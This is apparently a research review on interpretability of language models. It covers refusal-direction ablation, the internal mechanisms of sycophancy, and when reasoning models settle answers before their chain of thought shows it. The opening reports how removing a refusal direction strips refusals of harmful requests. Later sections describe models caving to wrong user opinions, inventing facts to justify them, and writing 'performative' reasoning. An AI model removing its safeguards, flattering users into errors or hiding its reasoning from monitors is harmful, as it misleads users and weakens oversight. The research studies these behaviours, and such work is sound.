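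Reblitz-Richardson suggests that refusal is easy to remove when it uses only a narrow part of what a model represents. Removing the refusal direction from the weights cut refusals of harmful requests from 57.5% to zero in OLMo, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama. It also reduced Llama's accuracy on 48 moral judgments from 75% to 60.4%, while removing random directions barely changed that accuracy. Both results fit the idea that Llama's refusal shares more with its moral judgment than OLMo's does.

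The other two models do not fit as well. Qwen's refusals fell from 100% to zero, although its refusal uses more than the harm direction. In GPT-OSS, where refusal appears to track harm, removing the refusal direction taken from the end of the prompt reversed only 4% of refusals. How widely the refusal signal is spread within a model may matter as much as what the signal depends on. The models also differ in size, training data and whether they reason before answering, so four cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

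## Tracing how a user's opinion changes the answer

Suppose a model would normally answer a chemistry question with "helium", but answers "hydrogen" when the user writes "I believe the answer is hydrogen". The opinion may have kept the model from forming the right answer. The model may instead have formed the right answer and then overridden it, as GPT-J did when given false labels in experiments by Halawi and colleagues. Or the model may have searched the options as usual while the opinion redirected the search towards hydrogen.

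These accounts make different predictions. If the model overrides its answer, "helium" should lead at some middle layer before "hydrogen" displaces it. If the opinion redirects the search, information about the opinion should reach the last token of the prompt before any answer does. If the right answer never forms because the model can't tell that the user is wrong, no internal state should distinguish wrong opinions from correct ones. In the logit-lens curves of Wang and colleagues, the correct option never took a clear lead under pressure. This is evidence against an override, but the lens can miss signals that don't resemble output words.

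### When the opinion arrives

Chen and colleagues used activation patching to find out when the user's opinion reaches the last token. They started with 2,476 four-option questions from science, medicine and engineering, and ran each in three versions. In one example, the correct answer is D, helium. The *plain run* contains only the question, and the model answers D. The *deceptive run* adds "I believe the answer is (B)", and the model answers B, hydrogen. The *label-swapped run* controls for the change of letter. It contains no opinion but makes B stand for helium, so the model again answers B.

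The researchers then copied the last token's hidden state from the plain run into one of the altered runs, one layer at a time. They measured how far each copy restored the original answer with the *normalised logit difference*:

normalised difference = (Δ patched − Δ altered) / (Δ plain − Δ altered)

Here Δ is the logit of the plain run's answer minus the logit of the altered run's answer. Suppose D and B have logits of 6 and 2 in the plain run, so Δ is 4. In the altered run they have logits of 3 and 5, so Δ is −2. If patching one layer changes the logits to 4 and 3, Δ becomes 1, and the normalised difference is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 0.5. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the preference for D.

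Patching the last token at a layer before the opinion reaches it has little effect, because later attention heads still bring the opinion in. If patching at a layer starts to restore the answer, at least part of the opinion must have reached the last token by that layer.

In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the label-swapped run had almost no effect up to layer 16, counting from 0, and a large effect from layer 17. In the deceptive run, the effect began at around layer 12. The logit lens results matched the later point, with all four letters staying close to 25% until layer 16. After that, the correct option rose in the plain run and the user's option rose in the deceptive run. Chen and colleagues use *opinion registration* for the arrival of the opinion and *answer retrieval* for the appearance of an answer. They found that registration also came before retrieval in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, where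 retrieval began after layers 17 and 27, respectively.

This result is much more informative than Wang and colleagues' swap at the last layer, but it applies only to questions on which a user's wrong opinion changed the model's answer. In Llama, at least one of the three wrong opinions did so on 32.8% of the questions that the model had shown it could answer.

### Separate heads for the opinion and the answer

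Chen and colleagues next patched one attention head at a time. From layer 17 onwards, the heads that mattered in the deceptive run also tended to matter in the label-swapped run, with a correlation of 0.85. These *answer retrieval heads* seem to fetch whichever answer the model will give. In earlier layers, the correlation was 0.26, and a small group of heads, which Chen and colleagues call *opinion heads*, mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion.

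Probes on the heads' outputs support this division. In the deceptive run, the opinion heads strongly represented the user's answer but not the correct one. The answer retrieval heads represented the correct answer in the plain run and the user's answer in the deceptive run.

Replacing the output of four opinion heads with their output from the plain run cut Llama's sycophancy rate from 100% to 13.5%. The rate started at 100% because the researchers had kept only questions on which the model gave in. The signal was spread more widely in the other two models, where patching ten heads lowered the rate to 18.6% in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma. Switching off a single head raised Llama's accuracy under pressure by up to 44 percentage points, and switching off any one head never lowered accuracy on plain questions by more than 6 points.

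The opinion heads do more than copy an option's letter. Eight of Llama's ten strongest stayed in the top ten when the questions had free-form answers, when the user gave the opinion in a second turn, and when the user described an option without using any of its words, such as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars" for "hydrogen".

Chen and colleagues tested whether these heads carry the answer itself or only a reference to it by copying a head's output from one question into an unrelated one. Copying the output of an answer retrieval head made the first question's wrong answer much more likely. Copying the output of an opinion head had about a fifth of that effect, which suggests that the output works mostly as a pointer to something in the original prompt. The smaller effect could mean that opinion heads also carry some of the answer's content.

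These results fit redirection well. The opinion arrives first, and the heads that would have retrieved "helium" then retrieve "hydrogen". The right answer never forms at the last token, but the model may still represent which option is true at other token positions, or in a form that the retrieval heads don't use.

### When the user only expresses doubt

A user can also pressure a model without naming an answer, by writing "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after a correct reply. Only four of the ten strongest early heads in this setting were also among the ten strongest when the user proposed an answer, and the correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.27. Some heads that reduced sycophancy when the user named an answer increased it when the user only expressed doubt.

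Several of these heads strongly represented the model's original correct answer after the user objected. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads suppress that answer, which leaves room for another option. This is closer to an override, since the model has already written the right answer. The evidence is weaker than for opinion heads, though, because a head could represent the correct answer without suppressing it. Gemma changed its answer in only 12 usable cases, too few to analyse its heads.

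### Heads that respond to a mistake

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) looked for signs that models detect the user's mistake, testing twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on two types of prompt. In one, a user states an answer and asks "Am I correct?" In the other, the model judges whether a statement is true or false. For each prompt type, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much their output differed between wrong and correct claims, using different facts for the two rankings.

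The same heads tended to rank highest in both. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 were the same, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%. Pandey concludes that these heads carry a signal that a claim is wrong, whether or not a user is pressing the model to accept it.

Silencing the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 81%, but barely changed its accuracy on true-or-false questions, which went from 69% to 70%. Silencing random heads with equally large output weights had a much smaller effect, so size alone doesn't explain the result. Pandey takes these results to mean that the shared heads control deference, not knowledge. Gemma can still judge true-or-false questions without them, so they can't be its only source of information about what is true.

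Another explanation for the heads' role in Gemma is that they carry the verdict. Gemma rejected 72% of the wrong opinions, so most of those prompts were about to produce "no", while most of the correct opinions presumably led to "yes". A head that separates the two groups could be tracking the coming answer. The direction these heads share does favour words such as "none" and "neither" at one end, and "yes" and "agreed" at the other. If silencing the heads only removed a push towards "no", agreement with wrong opinions would rise even if the heads carried no assessment of truth. Measuring how often the model agrees with *correct* opinions with the heads silenced would help separate these explanations.

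Pandey provides some evidence against a general signal for agreement. On contested questions with no factual answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, the direction that separated agreement from disagreement was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual mistakes, although many of the same heads were important.

Better evidence comes from Qwen3-8B, which agreed with every wrong opinion in the test set. A probe trained to distinguish its hidden states for wrong and correct opinions also distinguished false statements from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.85. The probe can't have relied on signs that the model was about to say "no" if the model always agreed. Here an internal state tracks the mistake even though the verdict doesn't reflect it, which is the claim in Pandey's title.

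In Qwen3-8B, however, silencing the shared heads lowered agreement with wrong opinions by 61 percentage points, the opposite of the effect in Gemma. The heads evidently influence the verdict in both models, but the difference in direction is puzzling. Qwen3's accuracy on true-or-false questions was 50% both before and after silencing, no better than guessing, so the test can't show that its factual judgment survived.

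### What changes after training, and at 70 billion parameters

Training a model to be less sycophantic seems to leave this signal in place. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with 39% of wrong opinions, while Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base but newer chat training, agreed with 3.5%. The overlap between the two rankings of heads fell only slightly, from 57 of 72 to 51 of 72. Removing the direction that separates wrong from correct opinions raised agreement by 27 percentage points in the newer model and by 10.5 in the older one.

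Pandey also ran a controlled version of this comparison by training two smaller models to prefer replies that correct the user. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. A probe trained on users' opinions remained about as good at separating true from false statements, with its AUROC falling by 0.008 in Mistral and 0.026 in Gemma. Training on the same prompts with shuffled preferences changed the AUROC even less. The information about truth was therefore still readable, and the training had mainly changed how the models answered.

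The heads' role is harder to establish in the largest models. Pandey tested whether they were necessary by replacing their outputs with average values. In Llama-3.1-70B, this raised sycophancy by 3.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −10 to 17, so the true effect could be zero. Copying in the heads' outputs from prompts with correct opinions had an effect but closed only 13% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt. Pandey suggests that large models have redundant pathways that take over when 57 of 5,120 heads stop working normally. This is plausible, but replacing the outputs would also have shown no clear effect if the heads were less important at that size.

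Pandey also used the logit lens to look for signs that later layers override a correct answer, measuring the gap between replies in which the model resisted the user and replies in which it gave in. In Gemma-2-2B, this gap peaked at layer 19 of 26 and fell by more than half by the final layer. Mistral showed a similar but later peak. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap was largest at the final layer. Pandey interprets the peaks in the smaller models as evidence of an override.

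The pattern doesn't establish that the model first favoured the right answer and only later switched to the user's. If it had, its resisting and sycophantic runs should look alike in the middle layers and diverge near the end, so the gap between them would start small and grow. A large gap in the middle layers means the two kinds of run had already diverged by then.

### Why removing heads can have opposite effects

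Chen and colleagues lowered sycophancy by switching off attention heads, while Pandey raised it in Gemma-2-2B by doing the same. The two studies selected different heads. Chen and colleagues compared prompts with and without an opinion, which picks out heads that bring the opinion in. Pandey compared wrong opinions with correct ones, so only the opinion's truth varied. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that Pandey's heads reflect truthfulness.

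The effects are compatible if the verdict depends on the balance between the user's opinion and the mistake the model detects. Suppose the opinion signal adds 3 points in favour of agreeing, the mistake signal subtracts 2, and the model agrees when the total is above zero. The total is 1, so the model agrees. Without the opinion signal, the total is −2 and the model disagrees. On another question, the mistake signal subtracts 4, so the total is −1 and the model disagrees. If a researcher removes the mistake signal, the total rises to 3 and the model agrees.

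No one has yet tested this balance directly, by switching off both groups of heads in one model on the same prompts. The two groups might also overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B, where Chen and colleagues' evidence is most detailed, the case for Pandey's shared heads is weaker than in Gemma. When Pandey ranked Llama's heads by patching instead of by the size of their output, only 3 of the top 15 were important both for opinions and for true-or-false statements.

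Redirection is the best-supported account when a user names a wrong answer in a multiple-choice question. Pandey's results make it less likely, especially for Qwen3-8B, that models give in because they have no information about the mistake. But a model could register that Sydney isn't the capital of Australia without having retrieved "Canberra", so an error signal that doesn't change the verdict is not evidence that the model formed the right answer and then overrode it. An override remains most plausible when the user merely expresses doubt about an answer the model has already given.

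### Agreement, mistaken agreement and praise

If a model represents the user's mistake, agreeing with a wrong claim should look different inside the model from agreeing with a correct one. Vennemeyer and colleagues found this difference in Qwen3-30B, using simple arithmetic and factual questions. They computed one direction each for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise, such as "You are brilliant".

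The directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. In those layers, the model's states distinguished agreement from disagreement but not whether the user was right. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat after layer 30. Between layers 20 and 30, the directions separated the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. Praise could be detected by layer 8, and its direction stayed far from both agreement directions throughout.

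This separation doesn't necessarily mean that the model has a special state for sycophancy. The two kinds of agreement differ in whether the user's claim is true, so a general agreement signal combined with a truth signal would also produce the separation. The questions were also so easy that the model almost never gave in on its own, so its ordinary verdicts can't have supplied the examples of sycophantic agreement. The directions may therefore reflect how the model represents a sycophantic reply more than how it decides to write one.

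Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered the model along each direction. Adding the sycophantic direction increased agreement with wrong claims but left genuine agreement unchanged. Subtracting the genuine direction reduced agreement with correct claims but left sycophantic agreement unchanged. They conclude that each behaviour can change independently of the other.

Both results could also come from a single signal for agreement. The model already agreed with every correct claim and almost no wrong ones, so strengthening that signal couldn't increase genuine agreement, and weakening it couldn't reduce sycophantic agreement. The researchers report that the separation also holds on harder benchmarks without these limits, including open-ended conversations. That evidence matters more here than the steering results on easy questions.

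The case for treating praise separately is stronger. Adding the praise direction made the model flatter the user more but did not make it agree with more wrong claims, even though its rate of agreement had plenty of room to rise. Training a model to stop flattering people may therefore do little to stop it from accepting their mistakes.

### Pressure from a group

Other models can also supply the wrong opinion. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 400 humanities questions that it could answer confidently, but added arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer. They placed these arguments in either the user's message, the model's own earlier turns or the output of a software tool. In another version, one of the three models argued for the correct answer.

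Their main measure, *yield*, is the share of questions for which the hidden state at layer 25 is closer to the average for the wrong answer than to the average for the correct one.

| Where the arguments appear | All three wrong | Two wrong, one correct |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | 75.8% | 5.3% |
| Model's earlier turns | 97.8% | 24.5% |
| Tool output | 98.0% | 44.3% |

By comparison, a single user who aggressively insisted on the wrong answer produced a yield of 44.0%. Much of the group's influence came from one closing sentence stating that all three perspectives agreed, which raised the yield from three anonymous arguments from 35.8% to 81.0%. A lone dissenter who asserted the correct answer without giving reasons still achieved about 80% to 90% of the full reduction.

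The researchers also trained a probe to identify the correct letter from the final layer's hidden states on questions without any pressure, then applied it to the pressured runs without retraining it. With four options, chance accuracy is 25%, but the probe was right only 18.8% of the time when the arguments came in the user's message and 1.5% when they appeared as the model's earlier turns. A weak or noisy signal would leave accuracy near 25%, so the hidden states must systematically lead the probe to another answer.

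This doesn't show that the model had lost the correct answer. Without pressure, the correct letter is also the letter the model is about to give, so a probe trained on those runs can't learn to tell the two apart. In the final layer, the probe probably detects mainly the letter the model is about to give. Its accuracy would then fall below chance when the model usually gives the wrong letter, even if other layers or positions still encoded the correct one.

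Patching gives better evidence about where the pressure acts. Copying the last token's state from the unpressured run into the pressured run had no detectable effect at layers 10 to 12, began to restore the correct answer at layer 14, and restored nearly all of its probability by layer 18. Attention accounted for the effect, and feed-forward blocks contributed almost nothing. This range is close to the layers 12 to 17 that Chen and colleagues reported for group consensus in the same model, so a user's opinion and a group's consensus may change the answer through a similar mechanism.

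Kumarappan and Mujoo argue that pressure mainly suppresses features that are active during normal reasoning. When they restored the 100 most affected features at layer 19, the probability of the group's answer fell by 21.9 percentage points, and nearly all of this drop came from features that pressure had weakened. But the probability of the correct answer rose by only 3.5 points, and most of the rest went to the other wrong options. The result therefore only partly supports the idea that pressure suppresses good reasoning.

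When the arguments came in the user's message, yield varied widely across models, from 8.3% in Qwen2.5-7B to 87.2% in Mistral-7B. The pretrained base models also yielded in all four model families. Their yield matched or exceeded that of the chat versions in 10 of 12 comparisons, so chat training can't be the sole cause.

Chen and colleagues likewise found that seven of Llama's ten strongest opinion heads were already among the ten strongest before chat training. In their test, though, chat training more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest heads, while the answer retrieval heads barely changed. Chat training may strengthen the response to a stated opinion in some settings and weaken the response to a group in others.

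### The opinion as evidence

A signal that exists before a model is trained as an assistant probably doesn't represent only what would please the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models treat the user's opinion as evidence and give it too much weight. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 by attributing the same wrong answer to different sources.

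The models followed experts and reference works far more often than the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. Still, an unsupported claim was more persuasive from the user than from a neutral third party.

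Shapira and colleagues also told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer. If the models agreed mainly to please the user, this should have reduced agreement, but it made little difference. Training for approval might still have caused the agreement, by teaching the models a habit of agreeing whoever sees the answer. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the models weren't deliberately seeking approval than that such training wasn't the cause.

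Attempts to reduce sycophancy can also make a model less willing to accept reliable information. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5, but it also accepted a reliable source's suggestion in only 27% of cases, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. In half of these cases, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct. In open-weight models, removing a small set of weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less responsive to reliable corrections. Some components that carry a user's opinion may therefore also carry useful information from other sources. Chen and colleagues' accuracy checks on plain questions would not detect this side effect, because those prompts give the model no new information.

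### When the model reasons first

Most of these experiments make the model answer at once. Feng and colleagues compared direct answers with answers after a chain of thought in six models. The table shows how often each model gave up an originally correct answer for the one a user suggested:

| Model | Direct answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 25.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% |
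| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 14.5% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% |

Reasoning reduced sycophancy in every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the rate doubled. These net figures combine changes in both directions. On questions with a correct answer, reasoning removed sycophancy in 332 of Qwen's cases and introduced it in 26; for Claude, the counts were 49 and 159.

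A lower sycophancy rate doesn't always mean the model kept its original answer. When the prompt included a user's opinion, Llama switched to a third option, neither its original answer nor the user's, in about 31% of cases after reasoning, compared with 4% when answering directly. Feng and colleagues regard these changes as independent reasoning. The changes aren't sycophantic by the study's definition, but some could still be errors.

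Reasoning can also make sycophancy harder to recognise from the text. When a model gave in on a factual question, its chain of thought most often supported another answer, or none, and then abruptly concluded with the user's. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact that led to the user's answer. On questions of opinion, it tended to list only the advantages of the user's choice. Feng and colleagues describe such reasoning as deceptive, but models also make mistakes when no one has suggested an answer. Showing that the user's opinion leads to such errors would require comparing how often they occur with and without it.

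The chain of thought was often uninformative when reasoning helped, too. In most cases where a model moved away from the user's answer, the text didn't mention the user's opinion or discuss the user's option more than the others.

Feng and colleagues divided each chain of thought into ten equal parts and used the tuned lens to track the model's internal preference between its original answer and the user's. As the text progressed, the preference moved away from the user's answer in cases where reasoning corrected sycophancy, and towards the user's answer in cases where reasoning introduced it. They conclude that sycophancy develops during reasoning and is not fixed by the prompt.

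Part of this pattern follows from how the cases were grouped. A "corrected" case is one in which the model agreed with the user when answering directly and disagreed after reasoning, so its curve should start near the user's answer and must end away from it. The path between those points is the informative part, but an average over many cases can look gradual even if the answer changed suddenly in each case, at different sentences. The instruction to think step by step had already shifted the models' preference away from the user's answer before any reasoning text appeared, so some of the benefit came from the prompt and not from the reasoning.

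## Finding when a reasoning model settles its answer

A reasoning model can settle its answer at any point in its chain of thought. Researchers time this in four ways, each with its own test of when the model has decided:

| Method | What researchers do at a given point in the text | When the answer counts as settled |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answering | End the reasoning and make the model answer | The forced answer stops changing |
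| Resampling | Let the model continue many times | Nearly all continuations reach the same answer |
| Probe | Predict the eventual answer from hidden states | The prediction is accurate or confident |
| Fixed answer set | Compare the model's own probabilities for each possible answer | The eventual answer is clearly ahead and stays ahead |

### What each method measures

In forced answering, researchers cut the chain of thought after a given sentence, insert the marker that ends the reasoning, and add the opening words of an answer for the model to complete. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this after every sentence and recorded when the answer last changed. Suppose the forced answers after nine sentences are C, C, B, C, C, D, D, D and D. The answer changes three times and settles on D at the sixth sentence.

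Brief switches like the one to B were common, so Datta and colleagues also smoothed the results by accepting a new answer only once it had lasted several sentences. With a three-sentence rule, B is ignored and D counts from the eighth sentence. But the rule misses an answer that first appears in the last two sentences, so the chain looks as though it never changed.

A model that gives the correct answer when forced to respond may still change it later. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore separately measures whether the model can give the right answer when asked and whether it would still be right at every later point. The paper discards replies that resume the calculation, because they show what the model can still work out rather than what it has already settled.

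Resampling lets the model continue reasoning from a partial chain. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) cuts each chain at every tenth of its length, generates 16 continuations from each cut, and defines commitment as the share that reach the original answer. With 16 continuations, a share of 75% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 90%, so small changes between cuts are weak evidence of a real change. A baseline from before any reasoning is also needed, because if 14 of 16 fresh attempts reach the original answer, the model was already likely to give it from the question alone.

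Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that resampling needs randomness. A model that always picks the top-ranked token reproduces the same text from any point in its own output, so its continuations would all agree even if it hadn't settled on an answer.

Probes take little compute to run once trained, but their accuracy depends on which tokens they read. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that probes on a single token's hidden state did little better than chance at predicting the eventual answer to four-option questions. Their accuracy was no more than 32%, according to a summary, also titled *Reasoning Theater*, from Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study. An *attention probe*, which learns how much weight to give each token so far, averaged 88%.

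Zhang and colleagues instead used the probabilities that the model itself gives to a fixed set of answers. In their main task, Qwen3-4B had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even, in five lines ending with a verdict. At each token before the verdict, they calculated how likely the model was to write each answer next:

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

If P(yes) is 0.04 and P(no) is 0.005, δ is about 2.1. Counting only these two answers, "yes" has a probability of 89%, even though the model would most likely write something else at that point. The *commitment time* is the first token at which the eventual answer is ahead by at least 2 (a two-answer probability of 88%) and after which it never falls behind. The *lead* is the number of tokens from the commitment time until the text reveals the answer.

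The average lead was 17 to 20 tokens in three versions of this task and 31 in a task that compared two sums. It was shorter but still positive in a stricter replication. The measure tracks the answer the model will give, even if that answer is wrong. In the comparison task, eight wrong answers were also settled before the model wrote them. The measure requires a list of possible answers and depends on how the researchers word them.

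The methods can give different results at the same sentence. Suppose a model would answer B if stopped there, but usually finds a mistake later, so 12 of 16 continuations end in D. Forced answering gives B, while resampling shows that D is already likely. A probe trained on eventual answers might also predict D.

### Choices readable before the reasoning starts

Esakkiraja and colleagues used single-token probes to predict tool calls before the model had done any reasoning. They tested the probes on two models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two benchmarks. The AUROC was above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark pairs and above 0.90 in the fourth. One benchmark, When2Call, includes requests that the model should answer directly, requests it should decline, and requests for which it should ask for missing details. The other, built from BFCL, mixes simple requests that a tool can handle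 with requests that no available tool fits.

The AUROC dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then rose almost to 1 by the end. The prediction made before the reasoning matched the one made at the end more than 80% of the time. The dip could mean the model briefly reconsidered. It could also come from making each prediction from a single token, since the opening sentences often restate the request and their hidden states may carry less information about the choice.

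Steering along the tool-call direction had widely varying effects. The table shows how many choices changed at the strongest setting, out of 100 cases in each direction:

| Model | Benchmark | Calls prevented | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because GLM needed a larger multiplier on BFCL, where its hidden states are larger. The control changed no choices, but it tested only one unrelated direction.

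The steering shows that the direction influences the choice, but not that the model had already chosen when it began reasoning, because the researchers added the direction while the model read the prompt and at every token it wrote. The effect was larger when Qwen3-4B reasoned than when it answered at once, where steering induced only 29% of calls on When2Call and 27% on BFCL. If the choice had been fixed beforehand, reasoning should have made less difference.

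Some choices were probably less settled than others. On When2Call, Qwen3-4B's original reasoning averaged 420 tokens in the cases where steering later induced a call, and 158 where it did not. The cases that steering changed had longer original reasoning in all eight comparisons across models, benchmarks and directions.

The reasoning text often justified the induced choice. Two other language models compared the text with and without steering, and agreed on how to classify 161 of the 215 induced tool calls. In 108 of these, the steered model had invented facts, settings or user intentions. In another 48, it acknowledged an obstacle, such as an unsuitable tool, but dismissed it on weak grounds. Some invention is expected, because a model with no suitable tool can hardly justify a call without inventing something.

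Steering against a tool call more often produced long or wavering reasoning. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B searched for one immediately without steering. With steering, it debated whether the city's name needed a state, wrote nearly three times as much, and then asked the user for more details.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found early answers in ordinary chat models prompted to think step by step. They tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models on four kinds of yes-or-no question and placed their probes at the last token before the reasoning. They also rewrote the models' correct reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer, and checked whether the models followed it. The first two columns of figures are averages over the five models:

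| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy gained by reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 points | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | −0.2 points | 10–38% |
| Judging sports statements | 0.910 | 9.4 points | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 9.7 points | 18–40% |

The probes predicted early answers best where reasoning added little. On the anachronism task they predicted the answers almost perfectly, yet misleading reasoning overturned more than half of those answers in every model, so an answer that a probe can predict can still change. By contrast, replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed no more than 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models could usually reach their answers without the reasoning text.

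Steering along the probe's direction changed more answers than steering along random directions of the same size. Random directions also had a considerable effect, which levelled off at around 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two answers. An earlier abstract of *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* reported that steering changed the answer in over 50% of cases, while the revised paper says only that it "often" does. As in the tool experiment, the steering continued throughout the response, so it could have acted directly on the final answer.

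In one case, steering led a model to write that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then accept a statement that depended on that claim. Cox and colleagues take such coherent inventions as evidence that steering changes the answer without destroying the model's ability to reason. But of the 200 changed answers they drew at random to check their classifications, only 47 had originally been labelled as coherent inventions. In 108, the reasoning contained false statements and the conclusion didn't follow from them, so strong steering often did damage the reasoning.

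The early signal was weaker in the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. Probes on this model exceeded an AUROC of 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect on all four tasks. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models work out more of their answers in the text they generate. This may depend on the type of decision, since Esakkiraja and colleagues could accurately predict GPT-OSS-20B's tool calls before it began to reason.

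### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana and colleagues tested two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B, on questions of different difficulty. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU test whose questions mostly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. At points along each chain of thought, the researchers predicted the final answer with an attention probe and with forced answering. In a third method, a *text monitor*, another language model read the reasoning so far and identified which answer it had reached, if any.

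On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were already accurate at the start, well before the monitor could identify an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. In one MMLU case, about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe predicted an answer with over 90% confidence before DeepSeek-R1 began to reason. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times.

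The researchers call such text *performative*. Goodfire adds that the word describes a mismatch between the text and the hidden states and does not imply deception. To measure this mismatch, the researchers compared how quickly the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose through the text. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, where 0 means both rose at the same rate. Part of the MMLU gap is unavoidable, because a probe that starts out accurate has little room to improve.

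Smaller models provide a useful check because the same questions are harder for them. In versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the probe generally predicted the answer to an MMLU question less accurately at the start of the reasoning than it did in the full model. For the smallest version, the probe's accuracy began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. The 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions gave similar results, so accuracy did not increase steadily with model size.

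Some signs of deliberation in the text seem to reflect real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU chains, the probe started at least 90% confident in DeepSeek-R1's final answer and stayed there. These chains contained 0.020 moments of backtracking, reconsideration or sudden realisation per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. Whether these moments came before or after a shift in the probe's confidence varied between models and benchmarks.

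Datta and colleagues found a similar split between tasks using forced answers. For Qwen3-4B, they report that the answer changed in only 32% of queries overall, but the smoothed results vary widely:

| Task | Queries in which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| Choosing one tool from a list | 1% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 33% |
| Writing a search query | 37% |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 77% |

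The overall figure therefore depends as much on the mix of tasks as on the model. Tool selection was similarly stable in all the models tested, which chose the same tool throughout in at least 96% of cases.

Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 760 tokens after its last change of answer. This average appears to cover only queries in which the answer changed, since without a change, all of the reasoning would count as coming after the decision. If so, the tool-selection part of the average comes from only about 12 queries. The figure is still good evidence that long stretches of text often leave the forced answer unchanged, but it is a less precise estimate of waste per query.

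### A sudden commitment

The gradual rise on GPQA-Diamond is an average, which can hide sudden changes on individual questions. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked at individual chains and found that confidence usually jumped at one sentence.

The researchers forced an answer after each sentence and recorded the model's confidence in it, p. They then calculated how much each sentence added:

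Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

The *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest Δ. If confidence after successive sentences is 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.85 and 0.90, the boundary is the fourth sentence, which adds 0.55. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Every chain has a largest jump, even if the model later changes its answer, so the definition doesn't guarantee that confidence stays high after the boundary, but it did in the chains tested.

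Scalena and colleagues tested whether the text after the boundary matters by altering numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. When they kept only the text up to the boundary and altered 20% of its numbers, the model still gave its original answer in 61% of runs. When they kept the whole chain and altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it did so in 95%. With half of the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%.

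The text before the boundary clearly matters more, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. When the researchers altered the later numbers, the model could still read the intact reasoning before them, but when they altered the earlier numbers, it had no clean copy. Heavy changes to the later text also altered more than a quarter of the answers. Scalena and colleagues call the later text *epiphenomenal*, meaning that it has little effect on the forced answer, and note that it may serve other purposes.

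Before the boundary, models sometimes became confident in a different answer and then dropped it. On a standard set of mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-20B's chains averaged 688 tokens when this happened and 306 when the model went straight to its final answer. Separate attempts at the same problem tended to pass through the same temporary answers, which suggests these answers were recurring steps in the solution rather than random noise.

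### Stopping the reasoning early

If a model has settled its answer, stopping it there should save time without making it less accurate. This practical use is also a test of the timing. All three groups trained probes to decide when to stop:

| Study and setting | Reasoning tokens saved | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Boppana: DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 68% | Kept 97% |
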